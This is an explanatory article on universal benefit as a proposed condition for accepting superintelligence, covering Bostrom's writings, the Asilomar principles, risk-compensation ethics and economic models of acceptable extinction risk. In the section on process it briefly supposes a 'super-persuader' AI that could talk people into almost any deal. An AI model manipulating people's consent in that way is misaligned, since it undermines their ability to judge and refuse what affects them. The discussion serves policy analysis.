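# Universal benefit as a condition for broad acceptance of superintelligence

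## What the proposals ask for and where they came from

Universal benefit is a proposed condition on building superintelligence, which is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The condition requires that everyone gain from superintelligence, including people who did not help build it. The idea dates from the early 2000s and owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, former director of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford.

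People defend universal benefit on grounds of justice and prudence. The argument from justice is that whoever builds superintelligence endangers everyone and should therefore let everyone profit. The argument from prudence is that people who expect a share have less reason to oppose the project, race for control of it or go to war over it. Writers often make both arguments together, so it helps to separate three claims. The entitlement claim is that the builders of superintelligence owe everyone a share. The inducement claim is that people are more willing to accept superintelligence if they are assured a share before anyone knows who will win the gains. The necessity claim is that people will not accept it without an assured share. Acceptance here means being willing to let superintelligence go ahead, with or without approving of it, and doesn't include merely lacking the power to stop it.

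The claims need different kinds of support. A moral argument could establish the entitlement claim even if a share won nobody over, just as a company that poisons a river owes the villagers compensation whether or not the money ends their protests. The inducement claim is about behaviour, so only evidence about behaviour can settle it. The necessity claim is much stronger, since one large population that accepted superintelligence without being promised a share would refute it.

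### Basic terms

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The definition excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it is good only at chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which can do things no single person can but are too loosely joined to count as one mind.

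The transition is the period in which people build superintelligence and it comes into wide use. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes it beginning with cheap machines that can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions may quickly build better ones, new technology follows in medicine, energy and other fields, and economic growth speeds up, plausibly by several factors of ten. The paper assumes this scenario without arguing for it, and its conclusions about sharing depend on it. Much of the reasoning would not hold if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology.

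A risk externality is a danger that one party's activity places on others who had no part in choosing it. For example, the owners of a chemical plant take the profits while the village next door lives with the risk of an explosion. The risk from superintelligence falls on the whole world, because some of the accidents that Bostrom and others fear would kill everyone.

Diminishing marginal utility means that each additional unit of wealth adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before. Suppose a woman earns $10,000 a year, and every doubling of her income adds the same amount to her wellbeing. She can choose either a certain $40,000 or a coin toss between $80,000 and her present $10,000. The toss has a higher average payout ($45,000), but it gives her an even chance of three doublings or none, which averages one and a half. The certain offer gives her two doublings, so she should take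 it. Much of the prudential case for sharing applies this reasoning to very large sums.

### Bostrom's early paper and the common good principle

The 2003 paper already contains a version of universal benefit, in a passage on what goals to give a superintelligence. Bostrom thought designers should make the machine philanthropic. He left open how it should divide its goodwill among people and other creatures, but argued that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient beings, should get a significant share. If the gains are vast enough, he reasoned, even a tiny portion would give a person a very long and very good life, so the exact division matters less than making sure everyone gets something. He worried that the builders would design the machine to serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it.

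This is a mild form of the entitlement claim, and the other two claims are absent. Bostrom presented the share as part of a good outcome, to be written into the machine's goals, and not as an offer to the public in return for their consent. The paper ends by recommending that people build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, and its argument for this does not consider public opposition.

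Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a longer defence in chapter 14. Its brief moral argument is that a project that builds superintelligence endangers everyone on the planet, including people who never consented, so fairness requires at least that everyone who bears the risk also gets a share of the benefits. Bostrom pointed out that this argument doesn't depend on egalitarianism, because someone who sees nothing wrong with large inequalities can still think that people deserve something from those who have endangered them.

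Bostrom gave two prudential arguments. First, if everybody stands to benefit equally from any project's success, there is less incentive to fight over who builds superintelligence first. Second, a project's sponsors might gain by credibly committing to share, since such a project would be likely to attract "more supporters and fewer enemies". The inducement claim does appear here, but its scope is narrow. Bostrom hoped mainly to change the conduct of rival developers and the states or investors behind them, and he was not writing about voters or public opinion. The argument about rivalry also requires that rivals benefit equally whoever wins. A small guaranteed minimum for everyone falls far short of that, because the winner would still keep nearly everything.

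The other part of the argument, if correct, would close this gap. Bostrom noted that if the observable universe is as empty of life as it looks, it contains more than one vacant galaxy for every living human. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, although the expected number of galaxies is the same. For someone with these preferences, a modest share of an enormous total is nearly as good as winning all of it, so self-interest favours a deal that guarantees everyone a share.

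Bostrom acknowledged exceptions to this argument. A utilitarian who wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives values a billion of them a billion times as much as one. People who care about rank cannot all come first, however many resources there are. Future technology might also let people buy things that nobody can buy today. If a person can live as a digital mind, a thousand times the computing power could support a subjective life a thousand times as long, and unlimited greed would make more sense than it does now. But he noted that physics limits how far extra resources can lengthen a single life, and he guessed that most people would still prefer a certain 2,000 extra years to a one-in-ten chance of 30,000. He concluded that the prudential case varies with the person and the situation but holds on the whole.

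Even where the galaxy argument holds, it shows only that sharing a superintelligence's gains with everyone is better than letting a few people keep them. Someone who would rather have no superintelligence at all may agree and still oppose both outcomes. The argument therefore strongly supports sharing as a policy but only weakly supports the inducement claim.

Bostrom wanted to state a norm early, while nobody could tell which project would reach superintelligence first. At that stage even a strong contender has a selfish reason to agree to share, because it may lose. That reason fades near the end, when the leader knows it is ahead. Bostrom compared the early uncertainty to the "veil of ignorance" of the political philosopher John Rawls, behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will occupy in it. A formal worldwide collaboration looked hard to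 set up before many more people had recognised the prospect of superintelligence, and it might speed up the technology before anyone knew how to control it. A moral norm avoided both problems because it required no treaty and did not hasten the work.

Bostrom proposed a norm called the common good principle. It has two halves: superintelligence should serve ethical ideals that many people hold in common, and people should develop it only "for the benefit of all of humanity". He meant the wording to be vague at first. Responsible individuals and organisations could adopt the principle voluntarily, and governments could later write it into law and treaty, but someone would eventually have to turn it into precise requirements that outsiders can verify. He thought it compatible with ordinary business, for instance through a windfall clause, in which a firm commits in advance to give away profits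 above some very high threshold.

"For the benefit of all of humanity" states a purpose so vaguely that a developer could profess it while paying out nothing, on the ground that new medicines and cheap goods will reach everyone in time. In *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, one participant objected that everybody would favour the principle before superintelligence existed, but whoever then gained an advantage was unlikely to share it, particularly with competitors or enemies. The participant saw hope only in projects so intertwined from the start that no party could break away. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments the group discussed, said that AI was already in an arms race, driven by competition between firms as well as between states. If he was right, some contenders had interests to protect before anyone proposed the norm, and they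 were less ignorant of their own prospects than Bostrom's argument requires.

### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, in 2017. The conference produced the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 short statements that more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers have signed. Three of them concern sharing. Under Principle 14, "Shared Benefit", AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". Under Principle 15, "Shared Prosperity", the wealth that AI creates should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity. Principle 23, "Common Good", applies only to superintelligence. It repeats both halves of Bostrom's principle in reverse order and adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization".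 A 2023 resolution in the California Legislature, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, reproduced the list.

The three statements differ in strength. "As many people as possible" allows some people to be left out if they can't be reached, whereas the Common Good principle covers all humanity. All three are norms for how developers should behave, stated without argument. They are closest to the entitlement claim, and they contain no prediction about how the public or rival states would respond.

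In an interview with Conn (2017), published as *Joshua Greene Interview*, the Harvard psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene, who studies moral judgement, compared AI with clean water and the atmosphere. Many people regard these as belonging to the whole species rather than to whoever reaches them first. He also made a point about timing that he credited to Bostrom's book as well. People may bet on one firm or country over another, but nobody really knows who will get the power first, so most people are comfortable saying that it should serve the common good. They may feel differently once they hold it. Greene therefore saw practical value in setting the expectation before anyone has a strong selfish interest in violating it.

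His argument resembles Bostrom's, but Bostrom appealed to the self-interest of contenders who might lose, and hoped they would strike a bargain while the outcome was still uncertain. Greene wanted a culture with norms and institutions strong enough to restrain the winner afterwards, when the winner's self-interest would favor not sharing, and he acknowledged that the principles have no legal force. Neither predicted that a promise of sharing would win over the public. Greene came closest to the inducement claim when he told Conn that the only reason to race ahead at the expense of safety is the belief that the benefits of racing will go disproportionately to oneself. This implies that sharing would weaken the motive to cut corners, but he did not develop the point.

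*AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collected reservations that others had at the time. The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that Principle 14 implicitly assumes consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its results are best overall. That view might justify severely harming a small group to make a larger one happier. His objection applies more to "as many people as possible" than to a guarantee for each person, since a guarantee prevents anyone from trading away one person's share to enlarge another's. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, wanted the principle to hold regardless of a country's wealth, so that people who could afford little would benefit too.

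### The policy paper and its three criteria

The most careful statement is the paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, all then at Oxford. They wrote a first version in 2016, revised it in 2018 and published it in 2020 in an Oxford University Press collection, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The surviving abstract of an earlier version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, already describes a search for considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy. One reader who compared the versions reports in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* that the main changes were a fuller section on decision-making and an explicit account of the paper's method, called a "vector field" approach.

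The method is a way to advise people who disagree about politics. Suppose that one reader gives economic equality a weight of 2 out of 10 under present conditions and another gives it 7. The method is meant to work out how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change both numbers, without deciding which reader is right. A person starts with emphasis *X*, the circumstances are *Y*, and a function *f* turns *X* into the emphasis the person should have under *Y*. If *f* simply adds one, the two readers move to 3 and 8. They still disagree, but both now give equality more weight. The function can be more complicated than addition, for example when the circumstances make some kinds of inequality irrelevant and others more important. It can be pictured as a vector field, which is a map with an arrow at every point. Here each point is a political starting position, and the arrow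 shows how that position should change.

Bostrom and colleagues admitted that the approach works only if there are patterns to find. If every ideology responded to superintelligence in its own way, *f* would be just a lookup table. They also left out any advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. Circumstances might give two powers more reason than usual to attack each other, but neither would want a general recommendation to attack more. The method yields a direction of change but no fixed amount. An argument about fairness doesn't move someone who starts with no concern for it, so they worded theirs to apply to an actor only to the extent that fairness is among the actor's standards.

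Their section on allocation, which covers the distribution of wealth and power, ends in three criteria.

Universal benefit requires that everybody alive at the transition, and anyone else whom it could harm, get "some share of the benefit" as compensation for the risk externality. The supporting discussion calls for a "commensurate portion", which is more demanding than "some share", but does not specify how much more.

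Magnanimity applies to values as well as people. The paper calls this epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. Some values are resource-satiable, meaning that a limited quantity of resources can satisfy them almost completely. If people object to such a value only because of the resources it requires, the criterion is that it be satisfied once this would take only a tiny fraction of total resources. Examples include basic incomes for all, community projects, works of art and help for animals. The paper describes a planner who cares mostly about consumers' wish for meat and only slightly about animal welfare. She permits factory farming in a poor economy, but as the economy grows she eventually legislates against it, as long as her concern for animals is above zero. The paper concludes that in a very rich world, raising the average level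 of generosity matters less than making sure it does not end up at zero.

They give three reasons for this criterion. First, many present stakeholders would prefer such a future. Second, people who want to be charitable, or at least to avoid being "a complete jerk", have reason to secure it. Third, under moral uncertainty, anyone who thinks a neglected value has even a small chance of being correct can honour it while giving up very little. One model for such choices is a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability.

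Continuity requires enough stability to keep order and limit two kinds of upheaval. Concentration means that wealth or influence becomes more unequal, with one owner of everything as the extreme case. Permutation means that people's future positions lose their connection with their present ones, so fortunes change hands even if inequality stays the same. Bostrom and colleagues list several ways superintelligence could cause these shifts. Income could move from wages to capital, which fewer people own. The first developer could gain a decisive advantage, and automated surveillance could let a regime survive without public support.

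An outcome can meet one of the three criteria and fail another. If a single firm owned the entire economy and paid every human a comfortable income, it would satisfy universal benefit, and magnanimity too if it also paid for the other cheap values, but this would be an extreme failure of continuity. A world in which today's rich stay rich, today's poor stay poor and the poorest gain nothing from the new technology could score well on continuity and fail universal benefit. If everyone received a small cheque while a cheap cure for a rare disease went unfunded, the outcome would satisfy universal benefit, at least on its weaker wording, but not magnanimity. The criteria also appeal to different people. According to a footnote in the paper, a random reshuffling of fortunes would, disruption aside, bring an expected gain to those who start out poor and an expected loss to existing elites, so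 continuity protects people who already have something to lose.

### What the policy paper has to offer on acceptance

The allocation section contains the entitlement claim, tied to imposed risk, and a prudential argument that comes close to the inducement claim. The prudential argument is that an insurance-like scheme to redistribute some of the gains from advanced AI would benefit people generally, because nobody knows who will build it and most actors value extra wealth less the more they have. The argument also covers power, on the ground that most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives. These claims concern what people have reason to want, and the section does not address whether promising people a share would in fact reduce opposition, racing or war.

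Bostrom and colleagues discuss racing and conflict elsewhere in the paper, under the heading of efficiency, and suggest different remedies: stronger norms of cooperation, better global governance and, in the extreme, a path that gives some actor enough power to stabilise the world. Where they connect order with sharing, they present order as a support for sharing, because continuity provides the institutional stability people need to strike insurance deals while the winner is still unknown.

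Their section on process discusses consent in a way that makes the inducement claim harder to rely on. They imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that can talk almost any unaided person into almost any deal. If such systems existed, agreement would no longer show that the terms were fair, and people might need a trusted AI adviser before their consent counted. People could also be persuaded to accept superintelligence without being offered a share of the benefits. The section also gives reasons for letting citizens take part in decisions, and a footnote adds that participation may help people see those decisions as legitimate. But a government could give citizens a say without paying them anything. The paper's only remark on gaining acceptance comes at the end, where they note that a proposal must also accommodate the particular preferences of the actor it addresses, so meeting their criteria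 would not be enough to win agreement.

Neither Bostrom's writings nor the Asilomar principles contain the claim that universal benefit is necessary for broad acceptance of superintelligence. The closest is a statement the Future of Life Institute released in September 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". This makes public acceptance a condition of building superintelligence but doesn't specify what would earn it. The public might consent because it trusted the safety work, or refuse no matter how large a share of the benefits developers offered.

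## Compensation for people exposed to the risk

The claim that the builders of superintelligence owe everyone a share of its benefits rests on an argument about fairness. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If a company on another continent loses control of its superintelligence, she may die along with everyone else.

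Building superintelligence carries some risk of human extinction, and that risk reaches people who had no part in the project and never agreed to it. Anyone who imposes a risk of death on others owes them compensation commensurate with the risk. This argument supports universal benefit, but we can't predict from it whether the girl's family would then welcome the project.

### Paying for a risk instead of an injury

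Bostrom and colleagues thought that people often overlook such risks in other fields too, so they proposed a general rule, the Risk Compensation Principle. Under this rule, policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom someone else's activity endangers, with payment for the "probabilistic harm" itself. Under liability law, the owner of a factory that explodes usually pays the injured, while neighbours who escaped unhurt get little or nothing. Under the principle, those neighbours would receive compensation too. The principle applies most strongly where nobody could compensate for the actual harm, because the victim is dead or the person responsible can't afford to pay.

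Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to claim compensation or pay it. The girl would therefore have to be compensated after the danger has passed and left her unharmed. In principle the builders could pay her beforehand, as an employer pays extra for dangerous work, but the sums are too large. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at $10 million, a figure economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. For eight billion people the bill would be $800 trillion, about ten times the world's output in 2017. People in poorer countries would settle for less, but even a tenth of the sum would equal that year's output, and only the gains from superintelligence could cover it.

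Liability deters carelessness because careless people pay more often. A share of the gains is owed only if nothing has gone wrong, so a reckless developer is less likely than a careful one to have to pay it. The share would therefore compensate people without making the project safer, unless its size depended on how much risk the developer took.

Money could also go towards reducing the risk. Jones asks how to make AI laboratories take account of the danger they impose on others, and raises the idea of taxing the chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research. In his baseline case, spending a whole year's output cuts a 1% extinction risk to 0.75%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how well money reduces it, the best level of spending averaged 8% of output. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or the money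 achieved too little. The inputs are necessarily guesses, but a person in danger might still reasonably prefer this use of the money to a direct payment.

Bostrom and colleagues warn in a footnote that a badly designed compensation scheme could discourage risks worth taking. Suppose a laboratory expects to earn $1 million from a vaccine worth $50 million to the public, but its work imposes a risk that its neighbours would price at $2 million. If the laboratory must pay for the risk, it will cancel the vaccine and the public will lose the benefit. Charging people for the harm they may do to others, without rewarding them for the good, can give worse incentives than ignoring both. The same problem could arise with superintelligence if most of its value would go to people who never pay the developer. Requiring the developer to share very large gains is less likely to stop a worthwhile project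 than requiring payment in advance, because a developer who expects to keep most of the gains is unlikely to give up the project over the rest.

### How much risk the builders add

Few people who take superintelligence seriously deny that it carries some risk of extinction. Jones cites a survey in which the median expert put the risk from AI at 5%. But the compensation owed for imposing a risk depends on how much the project adds to the dangers people already face. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that someone will probably build superintelligence sooner or later, and that it could then help prevent other disasters, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. If so, a developer who builds it early and carefully may make the girl safer on balance.

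This reply depends on a forecast that developers have an interest in believing. It also lets each developer argue that a competitor would have built the system anyway. If that excuse were valid for one developer, it would be valid for all, and none of them would owe anything for a risk they had created together.

The premise that the people in danger aren't the ones who create the danger has better support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which a panel answers questions in several rounds and sees a summary of the group's views between rounds. For most risks, the experts held the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern them mainly responsible, but judged other groups most vulnerable. The study concludes that the vulnerable have little recourse. These judgements are about AI risks in general,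 but extinction fits the pattern especially well, since it would reach people who have never used the technology.

### Compensation without consent

Even if the girl gets her share, someone has still endangered her without asking. The fairness argument establishes what the builders owe her if they go ahead, but they may still have no right to go ahead. Similarly, someone who takes a neighbour's car without permission owes for the petrol, but paying for it doesn't give them the right to take the car.

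In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why a society shouldn't let people violate one another's rights as long as they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off in the victim's own judgment. One reason he gave was that people would fear some violations even if they knew they would be compensated. He also objected that full compensation leaves the whole gain from the exchange with the person who forced it, whereas someone free to refuse could have bargained for a share. Some injuries may also be impossible to compensate.

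Nozick didn't conclude that society should forbid every risky act. He held that people who prohibit a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to those they stop, such as an epileptic who is barred from driving and needs another way to get around. A dying patient whom superintelligence might cure could try to use this principle to argue against a ban. But the principle fits this case poorly, because Nozick had in mind activities that most people do and can hardly live without, unlike building superintelligence.

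Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, gives compensation a larger role. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Road traffic is a plausible example, since drivers endanger each other and nearly all of them are better off than they would be without roads. A developer in California endangers a girl in a village in Azerbaijan, but she poses no comparable danger to the developer, so the system can work to her advantage only through what she receives. On Hansson's view, then, giving her a share of the benefits could help make the risk permissible, even without her consent. The share would have to be large enough to make the gamble worthwhile for her, which is more than the "some share" of universal benefit.

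A simple cost-benefit calculation requires even less. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains that maximising expected utility allows a large enough gain for one person to justify any loss to another, and treats risking someone else's life exactly like risking one's own. At the other extreme, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes minimum conditions, or floors, below which a benefit of one kind may not freely make up for a loss of another. These include meaningful consent and the possibility of exit. Nobody could escape an extinction by leaving, so on this view payment alone would not be enough to justify the risk.

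If everyone's consent were required, a single refusal among eight billion people would stop the project, along with any other technology that carries a worldwide risk. A vote or a treaty is the obvious substitute, but neither would have to guarantee anyone a share of the benefits. Philosophers have not settled how rights limit the risks people may impose on others, and Steigleder judges in *Risk and Rights* that work on the question has not got beyond sketches.

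### Who is exposed

The people alive when superintelligence arrives have the clearest claim to compensation. Universal benefit also covers anyone else the transition could harm, which could include people not yet born. If superintelligence led to a lasting tyranny, later generations would suffer under it and would arguably deserve something for the risk. If it led to extinction, there would be no later generations to compensate. Compensation therefore cannot make up for what many philosophers regard as the greatest loss in an extinction, the loss of the whole human future.

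This gap affects how much risk seems acceptable. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. A person gambling for herself considers only her own life, so a deal could satisfy every living person and still be reckless because it also endangers everyone who might come after.

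Animals would also suffer in many of the disasters that could kill every human, but Bostrom and colleagues don't propose giving them a share as compensation. They mention helping animals only under magnanimity, as a matter of generosity, whereas the girl has a claim to compensation.

It is harder to decide whether digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers, should be compensated. Most of them would come into being after the transition and so would not have faced its risk, although some AI systems might already be conscious during training. The paper calls for protecting digital minds from mistreatment but does not discuss giving them shares. Equal shares per head would be easy to exploit, since the owner of one digital mind could make a million copies and collect a million payments. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem with votes and state support for children. One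 remedy they consider is requiring anyone who creates a new mind to first set aside enough money to support it.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) warns that people may credit AI systems with an inner life they lack, or fail to recognise one they have, and that both errors could cause grave harm on a large scale. Wrongly including AI systems in a fixed fund would dilute every human share, and wrongly excluding them could leave out most of the minds in existence.

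### What would be commensurate

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person faces the same probability of dying from it, which suggests equal compensation. But a ten-year-old would lose perhaps seventy years of life and a ninety-year-old only a few. Someone who thinks compensation should depend on the size of the loss would give the child more.

Nozick's full compensation is a more definite standard, because it sets the payment at the amount that would leave a person indifferent to the risk. But richer people would then receive more for the same risk, since an extra dollar means less to them and they generally demand more of them. A Californian would get a larger cheque than the girl in Azerbaijan, which few people who want compensation to be fair would accept. And since full compensation leaves people merely indifferent, those exposed could also ask for part of the surplus, as a seller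 who was free to refuse would.

### When a share makes the gamble worth taking

Full compensation can at least be calculated, and the same calculation shows when a purely self-interested person would accept the risk. Let *u* be the value of her present life, with death counting as zero, and let *G* be what the share would add if all goes well. If nobody builds superintelligence, she has *u*. If somebody builds it and the risk of death is *p*, she has a chance of 1 − *p* of enjoying *u* + *G*, and otherwise nothing. She does at least as well by accepting if

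(1 − *p*)(*u* + *G*) ≥ *u*, which rearranges to *p* ≤ *G* / (*u* + *G*).

If a person gains nothing from the project, *G* is zero and she should refuse any risk from it. This is the simplest form of the inducement claim. But *G* includes every gain that reaches her, even those no one promised, such as cheaper goods and better medicine.

Jones (2023) estimates in *The A.I. Dilemma* that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth roughly six years of consumption, so *u* is 6. Suppose the share multiplies her consumption by ten. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, *G* is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. She accepts a risk of up to 2.3/8.3, or about 28%.

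Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value as a person gets richer, and it is 1 for logarithmic utility. At 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much as the doubling before. The gain from multiplying consumption by *k* is then 1 − 1/*k*, so a tenfold increase is worth 0.9 and she accepts a risk of up to 0.9/6.9, or 13%. Even infinite wealth could add only 1, so she would accept a risk of at most one in seven, about 14%. The table applies the rule to other cases.

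| Consumption multiplied by | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| No limit | 100% | 14% | 8% |

For a person with risk aversion of 2 or 3, doubling consumption provides at least half of the welfare gain that any amount of money could, and a tenfold increase provides nearly all of it. If the risk is 20%, no payment will persuade such a person to accept the project, but making it safer might.

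The 14% cap also depends on income. With risk aversion of 2, it rises to about 29% for someone who consumes half the American average and drops to 7% for someone who consumes twice the average. Jones points out that poorer people have more reason to gamble for much higher living standards. Below about $11,000 a year, however, a year of life is worth less than a year's consumption in this version of the model, which makes no sense, since a person has to be alive to consume. The girl's family may well live below that line, so the formula is least reliable for the people used as the example in the fairness argument.

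A doubtful promise is also worth less. If she thinks a tenfold increase has only an even chance of reaching her, *G* halves, and with risk aversion of 2 the acceptable risk drops from 13% to 7%.

### Jones's estimates

Jones asked instead how long society should run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, his answer is 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached about one in three. The formula above gives a maximum risk of 40% for the same gain, because it finds the point where the whole gamble breaks even, while Jones stops once another year of growth isn't worth another year of risk. If the annual risk is 2%, he would never start. With a 1% annual risk and risk aversion of 2, he would stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

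Jones's fuller model has a single gamble at the outset and takes into account that people would get richer anyway. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With risk aversion of 2, an AI that delivers 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and one that delivers infinite consumption at once justifies up to 7.1%. The second limit is exactly half the one in seven from the simple formula, because with his figures ordinary growth would eventually supply half of the gain. With risk aversion of 3, the limits are 1.9% and 2.6%. If the experts' median of 5% is right, a person with risk aversion of 2 would be close to indifferent about the AI that brings 10% growth, and a more cautious person would refuse it.

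That 5% may be wrong. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be the main part of the risk.

Longer life raises the acceptable risk far more than money does. Jones supposed that AI also cuts the death rate from ordinary causes from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% for risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for risk aversion of 3. The extra years alone would justify a 25% risk, even if nobody became richer. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year plus the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5% and makes a lifetime's wellbeing worth a third more. Extra years lose value more slowly than extra money, and in his model a death from AI counts the same as a death from cancer.

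For the girl in Azerbaijan, then, access to the new medicine could be worth far more than a cash payment. Jones also assumes that everyone benefits. His model has no rich and poor, consumption per person grows, death rates fall for everyone, and a planner adds up the results. If only a few people received the gains, the planner might still favour going ahead, but those left out would have no selfish reason to agree.

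### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) bases its whole case on longer life. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building superintelligence would not be safe either. He counts only the interests of people now alive and assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching superintelligence would therefore increase average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

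The 97% limit depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. Putting Bostrom's middle-case discount rate of 3% a year into his formula lowers the limit to 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the limit is 72%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If the risk is high and research is reducing it, waiting is usually better than launching at once. In Bostrom's basic model, it is best to launch when another year of safety work would lower the risk by about as much as the chance of dying from ordinary causes in that year. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that point comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes eight months from a starting risk of 20% and more than nine years from 50%. A further model assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, so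 it is often best to pause for months or a few years at that point. Bostrom sums this up as moving quickly to build the system and then slowly to launch it.

People would disagree about the launch date even if they agreed about the risk. Someone old, ill or poor has less to lose and less time to wait, while a healthy young person can wait for the risk to fall. Because there is only one launch, some people will face more risk than they would choose and others will die before it happens. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. He also warns that people's stated preferences may not match these calculations. A grandmother may prefer a later date for her grandchildren's sake, and many people care about future generations.

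In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it as a general case for speed. The reply was that the interests of existing people are one part of a more plausible view, which has to be worked out piece by piece. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and in Bostrom's models people his age are less willing to wait than the young, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

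Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, and that taking this into account could lower the acceptable risk. The difference matters a good deal for fairness, because hardly anyone would think a generous payment to the survivors made it acceptable for a company to launch a product it knew would kill a tenth of humanity.

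Bostrom also sets aside how the gains would be divided, although he expects that citizens of the leading country and people who took part in the project might gain more than others. His figure of 1,400 years applies only to people who receive the treatments. If neither the treatments nor any other benefit of superintelligence ever reached the girl's village, her life expectancy would not change, and the risk worth accepting for her sake would fall from 97% to zero.

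## What a guaranteed minimum for everyone would cost

The world could not afford to pay everyone a comfortable income today. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects that the world will produce about $126 trillion of goods and services this year, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts the population at 8.30 billion. Divided equally, that is about $15,200 per person, with nothing left over for investment or government. Guaranteeing each person at least $40,000 a year would cost $332 trillion annually, more than two and a half times everything the world produces.

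The cost of the floor stays the same when the economy grows, so it takes up a smaller share of output. The floor would take 26% of output if output rose tenfold and about a quarter of 1% if it rose a thousandfold.

### The 2018 calculation with current figures

Bostrom and colleagues did the original calculation in a footnote. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people then alive would cost $304 trillion a year. World output would have to reach about $6,100 trillion for that to be 5% of it. In 2017, world output was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, so it would have to grow 75-fold. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poor countries, it was $128 trillion and would have to grow a little under 50-fold.

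They pointed out that this takes only about six doublings. World output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings would take about two centuries at that pace. But they cited the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence.

The table gives the same calculation for 2026 at three levy rates. Assuming a constant population, it shows how long the economy would take to reach the required size if it grew by 3.1% a year (the IMF's forecast for this year), grew by 10% a year (the rate Jones used), or doubled every year.

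| Levy on world output | Output needed | Multiple of 2026 output | Years at 3.1% | Years at 10% | Years if output doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $33.2 quadrillion | 263 | 183 | 58 | 8 |
| 5% | $6.6 quadrillion | 53 | 130 | 42 | 6 |
| 20% | $1.7 quadrillion | 13 | 84 | 27 | 4 |

At purchasing power parity the multiples are 149, 30 and 7.

The multiple for a 5% levy has dropped from 75 to 53 since 2017, mostly because of inflation. World output rose by 56% in dollars, but the IMF's growth rates imply that it rose by only about 26% in real terms. A floor with the same buying power as $40,000 in 2017 would now be about $49,000, and the economy would have to grow about 65-fold for a 5% levy to pay for it.

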